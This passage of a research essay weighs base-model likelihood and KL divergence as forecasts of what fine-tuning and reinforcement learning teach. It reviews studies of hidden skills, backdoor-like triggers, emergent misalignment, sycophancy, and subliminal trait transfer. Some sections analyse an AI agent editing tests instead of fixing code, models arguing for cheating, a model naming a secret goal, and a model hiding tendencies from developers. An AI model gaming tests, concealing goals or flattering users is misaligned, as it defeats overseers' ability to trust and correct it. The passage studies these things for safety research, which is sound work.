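| F and G, then 300 mixed examples | 75.1 / 89.3 → 98.8 / 100 | 96.0 / 98.7 → 98.9 / 99.8 | 19.2 / 53.3 → 86.8 / 97.1 |

The models that had practised F and G separately performed each one almost perfectly, yet none solved a mixed problem in 9,600 attempts. If chaining the steps added no errors, 99% accuracy on each step would give 96% on a sequence of four. Reinforcement learning didn't help the two Qwen models at all.

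Gemma did improve, perhaps because it could already solve a few of the training problems. According to its training logs, before reinforcement learning it had solved six of the 2,000 problems at least once in 64 attempts on each. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts. The test on 150 other problems was too small to detect a rate that low.

In models that had already learned both operations, a hundred mixed examples raised success per attempt to between 5% and 55%, and reinforcement learning then added another 27 to 43 percentage points. The same examples did nothing for models that had learned only F, although both groups had started with no observed successes. Here primitive coverage seems to have predicted a difference between the groups that full-solution support did not.

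Qu doesn't claim that coverage adds predictive power in general, and another row of the table supports that caution. After practising F and then 300 mixed examples, the models still got G on its own right at most 1% of the time. Their coverage was therefore close to zero, but reinforcement learning raised their success per attempt to between 17% and 40%. They had apparently learned to use G only as part of a sequence.

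Qu also suggests giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it finishes the rest. This tests the later steps in context, so it may be better than testing each step in isolation. The experiments are small and synthetic, and real problems rarely divide into steps so neatly.

### From 0% to 100% in stages

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model to solve a family of puzzles, each of which it had failed in all 128 attempts. The puzzles come from *Manufactoria*, a game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They turned the game into a new programming language, so the model couldn't have seen solutions in pretraining. For each puzzle in the family, the model has to write a program that accepts tapes containing a particular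 sequence of colours.

Rewarding only complete solutions got nowhere, because every attempt earned zero. Training in two stages worked:

1. The reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. This improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 1% of programs passing every test.
2. The reward changed to pass or fail. For about 450 more steps the success rate stayed below 1%, then it shot up. The final model solved all the test puzzles.

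Sun and colleagues describe the jump as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. The earlier two-response model produces a similar curve without any discovery. When plain reinforcement learning starts from a success rate of 1 in 10,000, the rate stays below 1% for about 99% of the time it takes to reach 50%. The important change may therefore have come much earlier, when partial credit made the first complete solutions possible.

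The method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where partial credit rose a little but the model never solved anything. Practising on easier puzzles could replace the partial credit, but only if they were the right kind. Puzzles about matching colour patterns prepared the model for the target family, while puzzles of similar difficulty that treated colours as binary digits did not. We can't tell these cases apart from a success rate of zero.

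Developers can also bring a solution within reach by supplying part of it. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) followed 147 maths problems that Qwen3-1.7B had failed 64 times each. After 1,200 steps of ordinary GRPO, the model still failed all eight attempts on more than 75% of them. The untrained model's pass@8 on these problems rose from 2.2% to 85.4% as the prompt included more of a teacher's solution. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes using partial hints during training and withdrawing them as the model improves. The amount of help a model needs to start succeeding is probably a better measure of reachability than its unaided success rate, although success with a hint that gives away most of the solution is weak evidence.

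### Reliability over a thousand steps

A behaviour can be very likely at each step and still hard to sustain. Suppose an agent has to follow a rule throughout a 1,000-step task, and follows it with 99% probability at each step. At each step, it is only 0.01 nats from a policy that always complies. If the steps are independent, it completes the task without a lapse about 4 times in 100,000.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula. With a constant success rate p per step and no chance to correct mistakes, the number of steps a model can complete with probability s is

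H = ln s / ln p.

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. To have an even chance of completing 1,000, it would need to get each step right 99.93% of the time. In the two-response model, going from 99% to 99.93% by training on one step at a time would take about 1,350 units, with either imitation or reinforcement learning. Raising the probability of couplets from 1 in 100,000 to 50% by imitation would take only 12.5 units. The smaller improvement takes longer because the model already gets nearly every step right, so most training examples change it very little.

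Real errors aren't independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers, then one word per turn, and asked them to keep a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. When the researchers put more errors into the earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Larger models of this kind still had the problem.

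Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, and they could execute much longer tasks. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet. At a constant error rate, a model needs 99.97% accuracy on each step to have an even chance of completing 2,100 steps. So the effect depends on how a model works through a task, and high reliability is possible. However, the experiment tested arithmetic, and a model following a rule of conduct may fail in other ways.

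Errors can also cluster in a few runs and leave the rest clean. For example, an agent with 99% average compliance per step might break the rule constantly in 1% of runs and never in the others. An agent that breaks the rule at least once in every run can have the same average. A developer who needs consistency should therefore measure the success rate of whole runs.

### Behaviour tied to an arbitrary trigger

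Suppose the target is to answer in couplets only when the prompt contains an arbitrary word, and one prompt in 1,000 contains it. Averaged over all prompts, the closest such policy is about 0.01 nats from the base model. The target looks almost reached because nearly every prompt requires only ordinary behaviour, but the average doesn't reflect the difficulty of teaching the model to limit couplets to prompts containing the word.

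The fingerprinting experiment shows that training a model to give a response to a trigger is often easier than controlling when the response appears. With one version of the training, the response never appeared on normal prompts. Inputs that resembled the real triggers produced it less than 1% of the time in 10 of 12 tests, but 20% and 36% of the time in the other two. Short triggers were less durable. When the trigger was the token "cf", later fine-tuning completely removed the response from 10 of the 11 models.

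*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains models on data with an unwanted trait while a specially made word is in the prompt, so that the models associate the trait with the word. Some of the trait still leaks into responses to prompts without the word. On a set of programming problems, one model's leakage score ranged from 0.044 to 0.137 across four such words, while repeating the fine-tuning with the same word changed the score by only 0.014. The words' accuracy during development didn't predict which would leak more.

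Confining a behaviour therefore usually requires examples of when not to show it. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains on prompts with the correct trigger, a wrong trigger and no trigger. It penalizes KL divergence from the original model on the last two kinds, and gives the prompts without a trigger five times as much weight. The model must also be able to recognize the condition. Greenblatt and colleagues found that password-locking worked less well when they assigned a separate password to each difficulty level in maths, because difficulty is hard to judge from the question. A useful measurement reports how often the behaviour appears with the trigger, with near misses and with no trigger.

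### Describing a behaviour and performing it

A model may readily write that an agent should check a file before deleting it, then delete the file without checking. The advice and the deletion are different responses to different prompts, so the probability of one may not help much in predicting the other. Pretraining data probably contains far more advice about good conduct than records of agents following it.

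*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) separates working out the right option from choosing it, using a game where the player chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B to apply a standard rule that gives extra credit to options the model has seldom tried, then to act on the result. Its calculations pointed to the right option 89% of the time, but it could still choose another. *PaperGuide* (2026) reports the same mismatch in a similar game. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reasoned correctly, it chose the right option only 41.6% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a version trained as an agent for reading papers.

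The gap between judgement and action can be much smaller in models that reason before acting. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares models' judgements about whether a task needs an outside tool with their decisions to use one. It takes the share of cases where the model judged correctly but acted wrongly, and subtracts the share where it judged wrongly but acted correctly. On tasks that always needed a tool, this difference was 42.6 percentage points for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-235B and 2.0 for the version that reasons first.

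A small average gap between models' words and actions can hide a lot of variation. *Lumen-bench* (2026) found that models' words did not match their tool calls in 8.6% of the cases where they made a substantive call, with rates ranging from 3.2% in Spanish to 16.1% in Mandarin. Estimating how natural an action is requires putting the model in a position to take it and counting how often it does.

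### Does fixing the method and context save likelihood?

One could reply that likelihood is a sound measure and these cases misuse it. A hidden skill is likely when the prompt contains the password. Gemma's rare successes would have shown up if Qu had sampled the training problems in advance. A model really does have a low chance of taking 1,000 perfect steps in a row, or of taking an action it only talks about. The reply is largely right for on-policy reinforcement learning, provided that researchers sample the actual training prompts with the same settings and reward as in training.

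The reply is much weaker for imitation training. The locked coding model wrote code like Pythia-1B's on ordinary prompts, so the two should have had about the same chance of writing a correct program. Greenblatt and colleagues had already fine-tuned Pythia-1B to imitate a strong model's answers, and it was still weak. The locked model recovered most of its performance after a few demonstrations, even though the prompts, training method and likelihood were all similar. Qu's hundred mixed examples likewise helped only the models that already knew both operations.

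Likelihood describes what a model does on each prompt now. It doesn't show whether an update on one prompt will carry over to the others, and in most of these cases that matters more. Fine-tuning on a few examples and measuring the likelihood again on new prompts would often give a much better forecast, but the improvement would come from having tried the training on a small scale.

| Case | Forecast from likelihood | Observed result | Better measure |
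|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arbitrary output | Out of reach | Six to 60 examples taught a secret response | Length of the rule, counted once |
| Skill hidden by earlier training | Weak or absent | One demonstration often restored most of it | Success on new questions after a few demonstrations |
| Known steps, never combined | Nothing to reward | No gain in two of three models without mixed examples | Success at finishing a partial solution |
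| Puzzles with no success in 128 attempts | Nothing to reward | All solved after training with partial credit, then pass or fail | Amount of help needed for a first success |
| High accuracy at each step | Almost finished | Under half of runs free of errors by turn 15 | Success over whole runs |
| Behaviour tied to a trigger | Almost finished | Easy to install, but often leaked | Rates with the trigger, near misses and no trigger |
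| Action that a model describes | Common | One model acted on its correct reasoning 42% of the time | Rate of the action itself |

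## From behaviour to goals

Saying that a model has a goal mostly means predicting what it will do in situations its training never covered. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a model as motivated to seek X if it favours actions it expects to lead to X. This definition describes the model's inputs and outputs, and doesn't assume that some part of the network contains the goal. A goal in this sense is a policy over all prompts, so it has a likelihood and a KL divergence like any other policy. But researchers usually measure both on training prompts or similar ones.

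### The argument from likely motives

The case for using the base model to predict goals goes roughly as follows:

1. Pretraining makes some characters and motives likely and others very unlikely.
2. Later training keeps the model close to the base model.
3. Training therefore selects a motive that was already likely and that fits the training data.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest version in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional figures and AI systems, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that response to that prompt. Someone who slips security holes into code without being asked is more likely than other programmers to be malicious. Training on such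 code should therefore make the Assistant more malicious in general, as it does in experiments on emergent misalignment.

If fine-tuning worked exactly like Bayesian updating, training data D would shift the odds between two motives g and h in the same way as a prompt does:

ln [ wg(D) / wh(D) ] = ln [ wg / wh ] + ln [ πg(D) / πh(D) ],

where w is a motive's weight in the base model and π(D) is the probability that a policy with that motive gives to the training responses. When both motives predict the responses equally well, the last term is zero and the base model's odds decide the outcome.

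Those odds matter much less when one motive fits better. Suppose g starts out 1,000 times as likely as h, but h makes each training response 1% more probable. The two become equally likely after about 700 examples, which is a small training set. *The behavioral selection model* also points out that the motives developers intend usually aren't the best fit, because a flawed reward is sometimes higher for disobeying instructions. Long training on such a reward may outweigh a high prior for good behaviour.

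### Are some motives likely before training?

There is good evidence that base models represent characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions in a model's activations corresponding to traits such as "evil" form early in pretraining and can still steer the model after all its later training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that fine-tuning models on stories about human characters can transfer the characters' traits to the Assistant.

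Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model named making paperclips as the goal, a stock goal of rogue AIs in fiction. They find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's later training rewarded this goal. But the opening words forced the model to name some secret goal, so the example shows which goal it was likely to name once it had to name one.

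None of these results gives a probability for a motive. A direction in the activations shows that the model can represent a trait, but not how much probability it assigns to characters who have it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the view that later training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, which might leave it with an unintended mix of behaviours and values. That combination could be far less likely than any of its parts. For example, if five independent traits each occur in a tenth of characters, only one character in 100,000 has all five.

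### Does training stay close to the base model?

Marks and colleagues offer two reasons to think that an assistant's goals come from pretraining. Later training may mostly draw out abilities the model already has, and reusing a simulated character is a simple way to fit conversational training data. They also observe that trained models still behave like base models outside the chat format. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a request for a poem about cats as part of a notebook file when the request was given without that format.

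But they regard the strict Bayesian view as somewhat too strong, and expect models to drift further from their base as post-training grows. Networks with random initial weights have learned to play Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without any characters to draw on. *The behavioral selection model* likewise predicts that the influence of pretraining will fade as reinforcement learning increases. A commenter on *the persona selection model* on LessWrong asks what happens once reinforcement learning uses more computing power than pretraining. Marks and colleagues reply to the general worry that the rapid growth of post-training in 2025 didn't seem to them to make their model a worse predictor.

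The meaning of "close" is also a problem. Suppose fine-tuning on bad medical advice can produce two policies. The narrow one gives bad advice about medicine and otherwise matches the original model. The broad one gives the same medical advice but misbehaves on other subjects too. Averaged over all prompts, the broad policy has the larger KL divergence from the original, yet ordinary fine-tuning often produces it.

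*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) cites an explanation of emergent misalignment by Soligo and others, who found that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the network's parameters than narrow misalignment and is a more stable solution. The argument from likely motives offers another explanation, that a malicious character may be more common in pretraining text than one who is careful about everything except medicine. But that likelihood counts the character only once, while KL divergence grows with every prompt on which the character behaves differently from the base model. If likely characters explain emergent misalignment, KL divergence over all prompts is the wrong measure of how likely they are.

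Marks and colleagues cite inoculation prompting as support for their view. This method changes the prompts in the training data so that they ask for the bad behaviour. Insecure code is no longer a sign of malice if the user requested it, and models trained this way on the same code didn't become broadly misaligned. When Kaczér and colleagues told a 7-billion-parameter model during training that it was an evil, malicious assistant, general misalignment fell by an average of only about 42% across four data sets, although the method worked better on a larger model.

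### Goals that agree on the training data

In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues built a data set of problems about greatest common divisors and fine-tuned a small Gemma model on it. In some problems, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked for confirmation. A model that confirms only correct answers and a model that agrees with everybody would write the same replies, so the data fit both dispositions equally well.

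On those prompts, the two policies have the same KL divergence from the base model and would earn the same reward, so no choice of β in a KL-regularized objective could favour one over the other. After training, the model more often confirmed wrong answers that it could have corrected, including answers about capital cities and medicine. It also got better at the maths problems it had practised and at a related operation.

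If a model reasons in writing before it answers, different goals may produce different text even when the answers match. A model that agrees in order to please, for example, might state that motive in its reasoning. KL divergence can help distinguish the goals only if the reasoning reveals the motive and the measurement covers the reasoning as well as the answer.

### Rare acts cost little on average

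Suppose the base model commits some extreme act once in a billion responses, and a target policy commits it more often but is otherwise unchanged. The formula for partial success rates gives the target's divergence:

| How often the target commits the act | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 responses | 0.013 nats |
| 1% of responses | 0.15 nats |
| 10% of responses | 1.7 nats |
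| Every response | 20.7 nats |

A model that commits the act 1% of the time is ten million times as likely to commit it as the base model, but its divergence from the base model is only a twentieth of that of a model that ends every reply with a question. It is also about 1/45 of the film-review model's 6.76 nats. Measured in the base-to-target direction, it is even smaller, at 0.01 nats.

A KL penalty during training deters such acts more than these averages suggest. The 0.15 nats come from only 1% of responses, so each act contributes about 15 nats. At β = 0.1, the best policy commits the act 1% of the time only if its reward is about 1.6 higher than that of the alternatives. The averages mislead mainly when a developer takes a low total to mean that nothing alarming has changed.

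Behaviour that appears only on rare prompts is even harder to notice, as with the arbitrary triggers discussed earlier. If the target changes behaviour on only one prompt in 10,000, a test on 1,000 random prompts would miss all such prompts about 90% of the time and measure a divergence of zero.

### Plausible sentences and unusual plans

People disagree about how much a KL term restrains a model's plans. Optimists point out that reinforcement learning algorithms have increasingly limited how far each update can change the probabilities of actions. They argue that a model trained this way should seldom adopt a bizarre strategy, even one with a high expected reward, unless something similar has already worked in training. Sceptics think the KL term acts mostly at the level of sentences. In their view, it keeps the output from turning into gibberish, but a model can still argue fluently for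 cheating on its task.

The chain rule partly supports both sides. It makes the divergence of a whole response the sum of the divergences at each step, so the total includes the plan. If a plan takes 200 sentences and each is 0.1 nats more probable under the target than under the base model, the total is 20 nats. That is about the same as for always committing the act that has a one-in-a-billion probability under the base model.

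But a plan can also depend on a single decision. Suppose a coding agent's base model would edit the tests instead of fixing the program once in 1,000 attempts. An agent that always edits the tests has a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats from the base model if it then continues as the base model would. By the mixture bound, an unusual character can have an equally low divergence. Always closing with "Does that answer your question?" gives a higher divergence, 9.9 nats. KL divergence depends on how improbable a step is and not on its consequences, so the sceptics seem right about what the KL term itself can do.

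The optimists' better argument is that exploration limits on-policy training even without a KL term. Limits on each update are less reassuring, because thousands of small updates can add up to a large change. Even if the optimists are right, limiting changes in actions is only a substitute for limiting changes in outcomes.

### Does a trait's starting probability predict what happens to it?

In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small instruction-tuned models on neutral data, either worked maths solutions or number sequences. They measured how much the probability of naming each animal in answer to questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" fluctuated during training. Probabilities that started higher fluctuated more, with a correlation of 0.83 across 40 cases with maths data and 0.87 across 60 cases with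 number sequences.

Some of this correlation is probably arithmetic. If training shifts every animal's log-odds by 0.1, a probability of 10% changes by 0.9 percentage points, while a probability of 0.1% changes by only 0.01. The likelier animal would therefore fluctuate more even if both were equally unstable in log-odds. The changes also had no consistent direction, so the starting probability predicted only their size. A favourite animal is also very different from a goal. The researchers tried to transfer misalignment through unrelated data too, but couldn't do so reliably.

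Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a more direct test in *Alignment Forecasting*. They fine-tuned 17 models on various data sets and asked which failures, such as deception or sycophancy, would become more common. For each of 16 failures, they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer. A failure counted as emerging if the model chose the misaligned answer significantly more often after training and the increase was larger than harmless training produces.

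They scored forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case where the failure emerged gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. The test used five stronger models and nine data sets that the forecasting system had not been trained on.

| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's own failure rate before training | 0.410 |
| How often that failure emerged in other training runs | 0.713 |
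| Both of these | 0.736 |
| Both, plus an AI's reading of the training data | 0.797 |

The model's own failure rate is the closest of these to base-model likelihood, and by itself it did worse than guessing. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the reversed relationship within each failure to the scoring, which counts emergence as an increase and so leaves less room for it in a model that starts with a high rate. Likelihood could therefore still predict how often a trained model misbehaves in total, but the result counts against using it to predict what a data set will change.

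The rate from other runs scored well because some failures emerge more often than others whatever the data. It is the same for every data set, so a developer can't use it to predict which data set will cause a given failure, and its AUROC within a single failure is exactly 0.5, or chance. Reading the data raised the score within a failure from 0.700 to about 0.8. The most useful result of the reading was a rating of how strongly the data set pushed towards its worst failure, and data sets with high ratings tended to cause many failures at once. This fits the idea that training selects a general character, but the forecast came from the training data far more than from the model. The final system (AUROC 0.801) is also narrow in scope, since it predicts multiple-choice answers after imitation training on 1,000 examples.

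### KL penalties and other safeguards

If unwanted traits come from moving too far from the original model, a KL penalty should prevent them. Kaczér and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four data sets of subtly harmful code or advice. They wanted the model to learn the narrow behaviour without becoming misaligned on general questions. They also trained it on algebra in which symbols such as + and × had swapped meanings, to see whether the safeguards prevented harmless learning.

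The first two columns of the table below show the average change from ordinary fine-tuning across the four harmful data sets. The last column shows the range of scores on three versions of the swapped algebra.

| Safeguard | Reduction in general misalignment | Narrow behaviour retained | Score on swapped algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 30–38% |
| KL penalty | 92% | 49% | 0–1% |
| Steering towards "evil" during training | 97% | 53% | 32–39% |
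| 5% random harmless examples | 87% | 99% | 29–38% |
| 5% selected harmless examples | 94% | 102% | 33–38% |

Steering adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training so that the parameters don't have to change to produce it. It worked well here but stopped a smaller model from improving at maths through reinforcement learning.

Kaczér and colleagues selected answers that were much more predictable under an aligned model than under deliberately misaligned ones. For each answer, they calculated the average negative log-probability per token under both kinds of model, then divided the gap by the aligned model's figure. They dropped refusals because they made the model less coherent. Apart from the scaling, the gap is the last term in the formula for the odds between motives, so the method adds data that favours one character over its rival. Likelihood is useful here because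 it can be used to compare two policies on the same text. However, the gain over random examples was modest, and each figure comes from single runs.

Kaczér and colleagues applied the KL penalty to the harmful training data, where it worked against the narrow behaviour being trained and halved it. The model could still learn some unfamiliar tasks under the penalty. It answered 45% of questions in Faroese correctly, compared with 42% without the penalty, while the original model answered none correctly.

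Azarbal and colleagues instead applied the penalty to about 300 separate examples of good behaviour while training Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. This gave one of the best trade-offs among seven methods, whereas mixing those examples into the training data didn't help. Random examples may have worked in the other study because the data was more varied, since Azarbal and colleagues also got better results from a more diverse set. In their sycophancy experiment, only examples about greatest common divisors protected the model from sycophancy on questions about that topic. A penalty apparently has to cover prompts close to those where the unwanted behaviour would appear.

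The timing of a KL penalty also matters. Yanagisawa and colleagues trained models on maths solutions written by a copy of the same model prompted to love a particular animal, after removing solutions that mentioned the animal. The models still picked up the preference, and the average probability they gave the animal rose by 3.32 percentage points. A KL penalty that was strongest in the first third of training and then faded to zero cut the rise to 0.85 points, while maths accuracy improved almost as much (22.2 points instead of 23.0).

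They also trained a model on maths solutions in French and tested it with questions in English. Without a penalty, 75% of its answers were in French, averaged over training. This fell to 7% with a penalty only in the first third of training and 39% with a penalty only in the last third. Accuracy was also higher with the early penalty, at 56% compared with 42%. Both schedules had the same maximum strength, so a penalty coefficient alone doesn't determine which traits a model acquires.

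### Measuring how natural a goal is

Measuring how natural a goal is requires prompts on which rival goals lead to different behaviour. In the sycophancy experiment, the two dispositions differ on prompts where the user is wrong. *The behavioral selection model* describes a test for two goals that are harder to tell apart, in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that seeks reward accepts, while one that seeks influence after deployment refuses, because accepting would reveal a tendency that developers would want to remove.

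Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that promised a harmless task if a coin came up heads and a very harmful one if it came up tails, and let the model continue the message. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. If it did so here, the divergence on that one word is only about 0.6 nats, but it shows a preference between outcomes, which a much larger divergence in style wouldn't show.

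A goal should also guide a series of decisions. A researcher could therefore build a reference policy for each rival goal and apply the earlier test of the mixture picture, which checks whether a policy's total divergence from the base model levels off as episodes get longer. Suppose the total levels off at 3 nats for a policy that corrects users and at 5 nats for one that always agrees. If these limits reflect the two characters' weights in the base model, the correcting character is about seven times as likely at the start. If a policy's total kept climbing, its goal would have no useful weight in the base model.

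The episodes must keep presenting choices where the goals favour different actions, since the total can level off during routine work because both policies do the same thing. The reference policies should also share a style, or differences in wording could account for most of the gap. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that selection by behaviour leaves out how reflection and deliberation might change an AI's motivations. Short episodes would miss such a change, as would a reference policy with a fixed goal.
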